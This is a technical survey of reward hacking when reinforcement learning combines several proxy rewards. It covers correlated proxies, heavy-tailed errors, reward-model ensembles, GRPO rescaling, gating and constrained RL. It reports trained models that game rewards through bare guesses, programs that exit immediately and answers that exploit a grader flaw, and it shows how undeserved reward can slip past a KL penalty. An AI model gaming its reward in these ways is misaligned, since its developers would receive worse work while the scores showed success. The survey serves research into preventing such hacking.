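Unhackability is too strict for most real proxies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a statistical definition of reward hacking. They measure the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that a *base policy* encounters, where the base policy might be typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Any reward with a positive correlation counts as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

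One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. But when the researchers trained the cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

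A correlation of at least r with one target survives addition. Let T be the true reward, P₁, …, Pₙ the proxies, and σ a standard deviation, all measured under the same base policy. Then

Cov(w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ, T)  
= w₁Cov(P₁, T) + … + wₙCov(Pₙ, T)  
≥ rσ_T(w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)  
≥ rσ_Tσ_sum.

The last step holds because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. Dividing by σ_Tσ_sum shows that the sum has a correlation of at least r with T.

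As with hackability, the proxies need a common target. Suppose the true reward is the sum of two parts with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −0.8, as might happen with brevity and thoroughness. The first proxy is ten times the first part, and the second proxy equals the second part, so each correlates perfectly with its own part. The sum of the proxies still has a correlation of −0.32 with the true reward.

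If the proxies approximate the same true reward but have different errors, their sum can be a better proxy than any of them. Suppose two proxies each equal the true reward plus an independent error with the same variance as the true reward. Each has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the true reward. Averaging them halves the variance of the error, which raises the correlation to 1/√1.5, or 0.82. If both proxies have the same error, the average has it too, and the correlation stays at 0.71.

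#### What a higher correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With all gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is the average of (r − 1)² under the base policy, where r is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's for each situation and action.

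Suppose a model keeps the half of its answers with the highest proxy scores and discards the rest. The ratio is 2 for the answers it keeps and 0 for the others, so χ² is 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the proxy gain is 0.80. Averaging the two proxies raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82, which raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.13 to 0.27. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is negative, so it guarantees no improvement.

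*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the worst true reward that a given correlation allows, and trains against that worst case. Its limits in the same example are slightly higher, at 0.14 and 0.30.

The formula suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in several environments, and the results are below. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

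| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

These results are for whichever of several penalty strengths scored highest on the true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

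The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches. As Liu and colleagues explain, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be in other situations. Adding proxies doesn't fix this, because if one of ten proxies gives 1,000 undeserved points in a situation the base policy never reaches, the average still gives 100 undeserved points.

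### When one extreme error dominates the sum

Correlation describes typical scores, but training selects for unusually high ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as the true value V plus an error X, and studies what happens at the extremes. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

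Suppose true value V and error X are independent, and a designer keeps only the outputs whose proxy score, V + X, exceeds a threshold. If X has a much heavier tail than V, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of those outputs returns to the average without selection, because almost every very high score comes from a large error. If the tail of X instead falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

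A sum of light-tailed errors is also light-tailed, even if the errors depend on one another. The sum of n errors can exceed x only if at least one of them exceeds x/n, so if the probability of a large value falls exponentially for each error, it does for the sum too. But a single heavy-tailed error makes the sum heavy-tailed if it is independent of the rest.

Averaging therefore protects much less against heavy-tailed errors than against normally distributed ones. Suppose each error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A single error has a one in a million chance of exceeding 100. The average of ten independent errors has about a one in 100 million chance of exceeding 100, and when it does, the reason is nearly always that one of them is close to 1,000. A single normally distributed error exceeds four standard deviations about once in 30,000 draws, while the average of ten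 independent ones exceeds the same level less than once in 10³⁶.

Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can still get a large undeserved reward while behaving almost exactly like the original. In the example above, a policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Its average reward would rise by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in a million would bring the same gain at a divergence of only 0.00003.

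The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for texts with very high scores. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rare extreme scores are still possible.

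Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that high-scoring answers are good if the size of the error depends on the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normally distributed, and only answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors. These errors are also normally distributed, with mean zero at every true value. The highest scores still come almost entirely from mediocre answers, because only those can have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why training against reward models eventually makes answers worse.

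Capping each term before adding them limits how much any one error can contribute, but it can introduce a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its rewards were capped.

### Features that every proxy omits

A sum can also fail because it leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources. An agent acts for this person, but its reward covers only some of those attributes. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends up at its lowest possible value, because the agent could otherwise take more resources from a missing attribute to raise its reward.

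Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose scores cannot fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16.

If the reward is revenue plus engagement quality, the system ends with 7.1 for each and zero for diversity and well-being. The total is 14.1, lower than at the start. On the way, the system may pass through the best possible state, with 5 for all four attributes and a total of 20. A designer who watched only the early stages would see both the reward and the true value rise.

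Adding a proxy helps only if it covers something the existing ones don't. Adding one for diversity raises the final total to 17.3, but well-being still ends at zero. No choice of weights on the other three proxies can prevent this, because none of them depends on well-being.

The harm in this example is limited because no score can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm is unlimited, roughly, if the agent can lower the omitted attribute without limit and gains in the other attributes can't make up for the growing loss.

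### Averaging several reward models

Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a language model trained to the optimum with a KL penalty, the result approaches that of training on the true reward if the reward models' errors average out to zero. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. If the reward models share a bias, the result approaches that of training on the biased reward.

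Even a modest reward bias can greatly change a policy's answers. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and a reward model overrates padded answers by 1 point. This multiplies the odds of a padded answer, relative to an accurately rated one, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a second model rates padded answers correctly, the average of the two rewards overrates them by 0.5 points, and the factor falls to about 150. If both models overrate padded answers by 1 point, the factor is still about 22,000.

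Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested averaging and similar methods. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimization favoured. On two of the tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs usually ranked different answers highest out of 16.

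Groups of five reward models worked better than single ones, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. But all the reward models shared some faults, and training exploited them. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats.

#### How many judges an average is worth

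The value of an average depends on how correlated the errors are. For J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) defines the effective number of judges as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test.

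Choosing from more answers can cancel the benefit of averaging several judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a designer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most √(2v ln K), under standard assumptions about the errors. If the errors are normal, v is the variance of the average error. For other errors, v can be much larger than the variance. For one judge with normal errors and v = 1, the limit with 32 answers is 2.63. For nine such judges with an error correlation of 0.39, it is 1.78. With 1,000 answers, the nine judges' limit rises to 2.52, close to the single judge's limit with 32.

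Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on maths problems, with a very weak model writing 32 answers to each problem. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain over the average result of the five single judges was 2.8 percentage points and statistically clearer. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

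Disagreement among judges, which designers sometimes treat as a warning sign, cannot reveal an error that all the judges make. If every judge overrates an answer by 1 point, their scores are the same as if the answer were 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab therefore conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer, or further assumptions about the errors. A single noisy outside judge can cause a false alarm, because its own mistakes look like an error shared by all the others.

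*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same limit in training. It trained a model on other models' judgements of its solutions, without using the correct answers. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but training still collapsed in the same way. Accuracy on school-level maths problems rose at first and then fell, while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

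Stopping early can avoid such a collapse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods that choose among a model's outputs, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. The theorem can also apply to a sum of proxies, because the sum is itself a proxy. But finding the turning point requires some measure of the true reward, because the proxy's score keeps rising after that point.

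## What training does with a sum of rewards

The proxies in the previous section failed because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Even when every reward measures what it should, training on their sum can fail if one is much easier to earn than the others. Economists studied a similar problem in how firms pay workers.

### Effort moves to the better-paid task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, or one task with several aspects. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more drilling in basic skills and less creative thinking. A factory that pays by the item may get more items of lower quality. This can happen even when the test scores and item counts are perfectly accurate.

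In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the burden on the worker may depend only on the total effort. Suppose an hour of production earns $12 and an hour of maintenance earns $10. The worker then spends every hour on production. Raising the rate for maintenance to $11 changes nothing, but raising it to $13 makes the worker spend every hour on maintenance. The worker divides the time only if another hour earns the same in both tasks.

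If a firm can't measure maintenance well, it may therefore do best to weaken the reward for production, or even pay a fixed wage. It can also give the two tasks to different people. A fixed wage has no counterpart in reinforcement learning, because a constant reward doesn't favor one response over another. Dividing the tasks resembles methods such as DCPO, which reward different parts of a response separately.

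### An easy reward and a hard one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse how this happens in language models. They say that a combined reward exhibits *multi-reward hacking* if its best policy gets less true reward than some policy that scores lower on the combined reward. This is hackability at the optimum, and it can occur even if each reward is legitimate.

Their model has one question and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for correctness and the auxiliary reward for brevity. The agent chooses among three actions:

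- Giving up earns neither reward.
- The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the primary one with probability η.
- The primary action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

Let f be the rule that combines the rewards, and suppose it is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the two rewards doesn't change the total. The auxiliary action's expected reward then exceeds the primary action's by

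(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

The two actions do equally well when they earn both rewards. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one only with probability ρ. If the rewards are simply added, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary action earns 1.10 on average and the primary action earns 1.01.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up always choosing the auxiliary action, from any starting policy, if η and ρ are below 1 and training follows the average update. GRPO's rescaled reward never falls when the raw reward rises, so the auxiliary action has a higher average advantage than the primary one throughout training. Training first eliminates giving up, then replaces the primary action with the auxiliary one.

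The auxiliary action can take a long time to displace the primary one. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 50% probability of giving up, 45% of taking the primary action and 5% of taking the auxiliary one. The primary action becomes more likely at first, and the auxiliary action takes about 10,000 updates to reach 99%.

Whether this counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If only the primary reward matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the true reward gives the two signals weights w_P and w_A, it is hacking exactly when ρw_P > w_A. With ρ = 0.9 and true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the final policy is worth 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the primary action. But a designer who values the two rewards equally has no reason to object, because the auxiliary action is better.

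In the model, the primary action is no more likely than the auxiliary action to earn both rewards. This leaves out an important possibility, since a real language model may learn to write solutions that are usually both short and correct.

### How rescaling can erase a weight

In the two-reward model, a designer can give the primary action the higher expected reward by setting the auxiliary weight below ρ times the primary weight. But GRPO rescales the total reward within each group of responses, which can undo the effect of this weighting.

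Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. The model writes eight answers to a hard question, all of them wrong, and four of them are short. GRPO calculates their advantages in three steps:

1. It adds the weighted rewards, giving 0.1 for each short answer and 0 for each long one.
2. It subtracts the group's mean of 0.05, leaving 0.05 and −0.05.
3. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also 0.05, so the advantages are 1 and −1.

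With a brevity weight of 0.001, every number in the first two steps would be 100 times smaller, and so would the standard deviation. The advantages would still be 1 and −1. In general, if K of n responses earn w and the rest earn nothing, the advantages are

√((n − K)/K) and −√(K/(n − K)).

Neither contains w, so even a tiny weight has its full effect in such a group.

The weight matters again if the group contains a correct answer. If one of the four long answers is right, its advantage is 2.61, while the short wrong answers get −0.22 and the long wrong ones −0.58. A small weight therefore works on questions the model sometimes solves but fails on those it almost never solves.

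Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before training stops favouring the primary action. The table covers groups of eight responses, where no response can earn both rewards.

| Success rate of the primary action (ρ) | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary action | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary action |
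|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

With GRPO, the auxiliary weight can be larger than with the unscaled method on easy questions, but must be much smaller on hard ones. Training data usually contains both, so a weight that suits most questions may still reward the shortcut on the hardest ones.

### Other information that rescaling removes

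GRPO's rescaling can also hide how many rewards a response earned. *GDPO* considers an example with two responses per group and two rewards worth 1 each. Using the sample standard deviation, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so training reinforces a response that earns both rewards no more than a response that earns one.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO also treats two combinations of rewards the same if they have the same weighted total. This is a fault only if the designer cares about something beyond that total. If a designer values one point of brevity as much as one point of correctness, training should treat them alike.

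A third problem is that the reward with the largest spread dominates the final advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates each reward's correlation with that advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

The effect appeared in models trained to translate English into readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

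### Four changes to the rescaling

MO-GRPO rescales each reward separately before adding them together. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original spread. A judge model preferred translations from the model trained with MO-GRPO to those from the untrained Llama model 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained with GRPO.

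GDPO also rescales each reward separately, but it then multiplies the results by the designer's weights, adds them, and rescales the sum across the whole batch of questions. In the example with two responses, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch-wide rescaling. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a model for speed as well as correctness, found that this kind of rescaling left fewer pairs of responses with nearly equal advantages.

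*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted total and changes only the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of all the covariances between rewards, including each reward's covariance with itself. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, so a reward with a large scale can't dominate the divisor.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights during training, making each one proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. For a yes-or-no reward that responses earn with probability p, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), which is 4.4 when p is 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.1 at 99%. Weight therefore shifts from rewards that the model almost always earns to those it rarely earns.

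The next table applies the first three methods to the earlier groups of eight. The first column of numbers is for a short wrong answer in a group with no correct answers. The second is for a long answer that is the only correct one in its group. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, except for MO-GRPO, which has none.

| Method | Short wrong answer | Only correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 2.61 |
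| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| MO-GRPO | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| GDPO, before rescaling the batch | 0.10 | 2.28 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.05 | 0.66 |

GRPO encourages the short wrong answer 38% as much as the rare correct one. GDPO encourages it 4% as much and CorrGRPO 8%, so both largely preserve the small weight. Adding SAW's weights to GRPO would leave the first number at 1.00, because GRPO would still rescale the total afterwards.

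#### What separate rescaling costs

Rescaling each reward separately changes the objective. Olaleye and colleagues show that it effectively divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, so the specified weights no longer describe the trade-off made in training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

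Rescaling each reward separately can also amplify noise. In an example from the SAW paper, a nearly mastered reward varies by only 0.05 within a group. Rescaling turns this variation into an advantage of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a real difference in the other reward, and the worse of two responses scores higher than the better one.

Rescaling each reward separately also doesn't distinguish every combination of rewards. If each response earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, the two sets of rescaled values are opposites and add up to zero. *GDPO* presents a three-response example, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), as one where its method gives nonzero advantages, but the values cancel there too.

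A different problem is that correlated rewards count their shared variation more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the correlation before applying the weights. But if the weights are a and b, with a larger than b, the second reward gets a negative weight whenever the correlation is above 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, this limit is 0.55. In a maths experiment where the correctness and format rewards were almost identical, training reduced the format score from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, models trained with this method earned more reward in training than those trained with GDPO, but were no more accurate on new questions.

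### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues propose *trust-anchored gating*, which pays the auxiliary reward only when the response has earned the primary one. For a primary reward R_P, an auxiliary reward R_A and a positive number λ, the total is

R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. This formula multiplies the rewards, so it is not a weighted sum.

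In the two-reward model, gating reverses the earlier theorem's conclusion, so GRPO converges to the primary action from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below 1. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward always has the lowest total in its group, so its advantage is never positive, even after rescaling.

The method also includes a test for choosing the primary reward. Developers train the model briefly on each reward alone, then choose the reward that moved it least from its original behaviour. Shortcuts tend to be responses that the original model almost never gives, so rewards that encourage them should move the model further. In every experiment, the correctness reward moved the models least. The auxiliary rewards moved them 2.8 to 23 times as far, measured by KL divergence per token. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't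 prove that a reward matches what the designer wants.

#### Results on maths problems

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard maths problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. In one experiment, the model earned the auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. In another, it earned the reward for giving a negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table gives *pass@4*, the share of 1,498 new problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

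| Reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average tokens with brevity reward | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian version | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
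| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every method except gating led the model to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. Gating scored about five percentage points lower than training on correctness alone, but its answers were 44% shorter.

The small weight worked only for the negative-answer reward with Qwen3-4B. It failed with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 all eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. The larger model learns to solve more of the problems, so fewer of its groups lack a correct answer, which may explain the difference. But the same weights failed on the larger model with the brevity reward, so a developer couldn't have relied on them.

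#### Was the shortcut the best policy?

The equal sum and the small weight both ended in nine-token guesses, but for different reasons. Suppose a shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and is correct with probability g. A policy that tries to solve the problem is correct with probability p and earns the auxiliary reward with probability a. If correctness has a weight of 1 and the auxiliary reward a weight of w, solving earns more exactly when

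p − g > w(1 − a).

After training on the equal sum, Qwen3-4B's guesses were always short and were right 20.7% of the time. The model trained with gating was right 43.8% of the time and wrote a short answer 70.5% of the time. With equal weights, the guesses earn an average reward of 0.207 + 1 = 1.207, while the gated model earns 0.438 + 0.705 = 1.143. The collapse into guessing raised the reward the designer had specified, and a better training method might well have produced the same result.

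With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training on the summed reward produced guesses that earned 0.28, while the better model would have earned 0.46. The analysis of GRPO's rescaling would predict this shortfall.

The minimum rule failed in a similar way. It rewards only answers that are both correct and short, so a bare guess has no advantage in principle. But only 20.5% of the answers from the model trained on it were both, compared with 33.2% with gating. Long correct answers earn nothing under the minimum rule, so the model probably had too little incentive to learn to solve problems before learning to be brief. With the negative-answer reward, the rule gives zero on the 95% of problems whose answers aren't negative, so the model loses no reward by giving wrong negative answers to them.

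Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but only with equal weights, and it collapsed too. The calculations above suggest that it would do better with a small weight. But in a tool-calling experiment in *GDPO*, the model trained with Dr. GRPO never learned the required format.

#### Programming and other models

The results were similar for programming. The primary reward was for passing every test, and the auxiliary one was for running in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 on 185 new problems was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the equal sum, 0.372 with MO-GRPO and 0.595 with gating. The untrained model scored 0.459, so training with the equal sum or MO-GRPO made it worse. Gating also reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

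When the auxiliary reward was for finishing in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, training on the equal sum reduced pass@4 to 0.108, and the model wrote programs that exited immediately. With gating, pass@4 stayed at 0.585.

Not every ungated run collapsed completely. With a brevity reward, Llama-3.1-8B kept 55% to 62% accuracy under the equal sum and the minimum rule by reasoning briefly within the limit. It reached 62.7% with gating and 76.6% with the correctness reward alone. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the negative-answer reward, the equal sum matched correctness alone for most of training before accuracy fell to 4.4%, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the failure.

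Li and colleagues chose artificial auxiliary rewards for these experiments so that they would know whether a response could earn both rewards. The theorems cover only two yes-or-no rewards in a simplified model. Gating also needs one reward that clearly matters most, so it doesn't help a developer with two equally important goals.

### Sums that trained well

Other studies report similar failures. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that length penalties under GRPO frequently cause length and accuracy to drop suddenly. But many models have improved when trained on summed rewards.

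*GDPO* trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On the MATH test, accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with GRPO on the plain sum of the rewards and to 93.9% with GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 26% to 0.5% with GRPO and 0.1% with GDPO. On the harder AIME test, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO.

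The easier reward still improved first. In the training curves for a smaller 1.5B model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped and then recovered. With GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) trained a 3B model on correctness and length rewards. The model's accuracy rose 9.9 to 11.7 percentage points from 21.35%, depending on the method.

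The inequality above helps explain the difference. A limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room to solve most problems, so a capable model can earn the length reward without giving up much accuracy. After training, DeepSeek-R1-7B met the limit on at least 99.5% of its MATH answers, which makes w(1 − a) at most 0.005 with equal weights. A bare guess would have to be almost as accurate as a full solution to earn more reward. With a limit of 200 tokens and problems that are much harder for the model, that margin disappears. A model that starts with high accuracy also has few groups without a correct answer, so rescaling rarely erases the weights.

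The auxiliary reward can also be the harder one to learn. In the SAW paper's tool-calling experiment, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the model had learned the format. SAW's changing weights improved average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over the same method with fixed weights.

Hu and colleagues trained a 7B model on programming with a sum of seven rewards. The model solved 14.9% of 228 new problems before training, 15.8% after GRPO, 16.2% after GDPO and 24.1% after CorrGRPO. The reward for fast programs already applied only to programs that passed every test, so these results don't show whether CorrGRPO would prevent the kind of collapse that Li and colleagues found.

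*GDPO* also compared reducing the weight on the length reward with gating, which gives the model that reward only for correct answers. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. With gating, AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Changing the weight also affected length more predictably with gating.

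## Weights compared with constraints

A designer often knows how much harm is tolerable but not how many points of reward to subtract for each unit of harm. For example, a company might want a model to be as helpful as possible with an average harm score of at most 0.3. The company could subtract a multiple of the harm score from the reward, which gives a weighted sum, or it could make the limit a separate condition that the policy must meet. The second approach is called *constrained reinforcement learning*.

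Let H(π) be a policy's average helpfulness, C(π) its average harm and d the limit. The constrained problem is to

maximize H(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The *Lagrangian* combines these into one number:

L(π, λ) = H(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Here λ ≥ 0 is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximizing the Lagrangian is the same as maximizing H − λC, a weighted sum in which λ is the weight on harm.

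### Turning a limit into a weight

Each multiplier gives an upper bound on how helpful a policy within the limit can be. For such a policy, C(π) − d is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its helpfulness. The highest Lagrangian over all policies is therefore at least as high as the best helpfulness within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that makes this bound as low as possible. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the best helpfulness within the limit.

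*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Like the proof about hackability, this proof relies on expected returns being linear in a policy's visit counts. Any mixture of two policies' visit counts is also the visit counts of some third policy. A graph of the best helpfulness against the harm limit therefore never bends upwards, so a straight line can touch it from above at d. The slope of that line is the best multiplier, and it measures how much helpfulness a slightly looser limit would add.

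The theorem covers several limits at once, each with its own multiplier. A single limit on the sum would be weaker. For example, limits of 0.3 on toxicity and 0.3 on privacy leaks keep the sum at or below 0.6, but a limit of 0.6 on the sum would also allow a model that scores 0.6 for toxicity and 0 for privacy leaks. Limits that can be met separately may be impossible to meet together, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

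For neural networks, the result is approximate. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, it can match the visit frequencies to within ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the visit frequencies is 0.1. The gap can also reappear when a limit must hold under the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive but disappears when only one environment is possible.

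### Why the right weight is still not enough

Suppose policy A has helpfulness 1 and harm 1, policy B has 0 for both, and the limit on harm is 0.3. An agent does best by following A 30% of the time and B otherwise, which gives a helpfulness of 0.3. The table gives the Lagrangian for this mixture and for each policy alone.

| Multiplier | Always A | 30% A, 70% B | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
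| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The highest number in each row is an upper bound on helpfulness. The lowest of these bounds is 0.30, at a multiplier of 1, so the duality gap is zero. But at that multiplier, every mixture of A and B earns the same reward, so an agent trained on helpfulness minus harm could always follow A, with more than three times the permitted harm, and still earn the maximum. With any weight below 1, the agent does best to always follow A, and with any weight above 1, to always follow B, so no weight makes the 30% mixture the only best policy.

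*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why this happens in general. For any single reward, at least one of the best policies never chooses at random. A constrained problem may require random choices, in which case maximizing a single reward is not enough to solve it. Szepesvári compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random. Every strategy then wins equally often, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. Little randomness is needed. Eitan Altman's book on constrained problems shows that with n constraints, at least one of the best policies chooses at random in at most n states.

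The best policy under a limit can also depend on how often the agent faces each situation. In Szepesvári's example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there or step right, which brings both a reward and a penalty. An agent that starts on the right has no choice and earns credit that offsets the penalty. If 80% of runs start on the left, the agent must stay there at least 75% of the time to meet the limit. If 60% do, the minimum falls to a third. Similarly, under a limit on a language model's average harm, the permitted behaviour on dangerous prompts depends on the share of prompts that are harmless.

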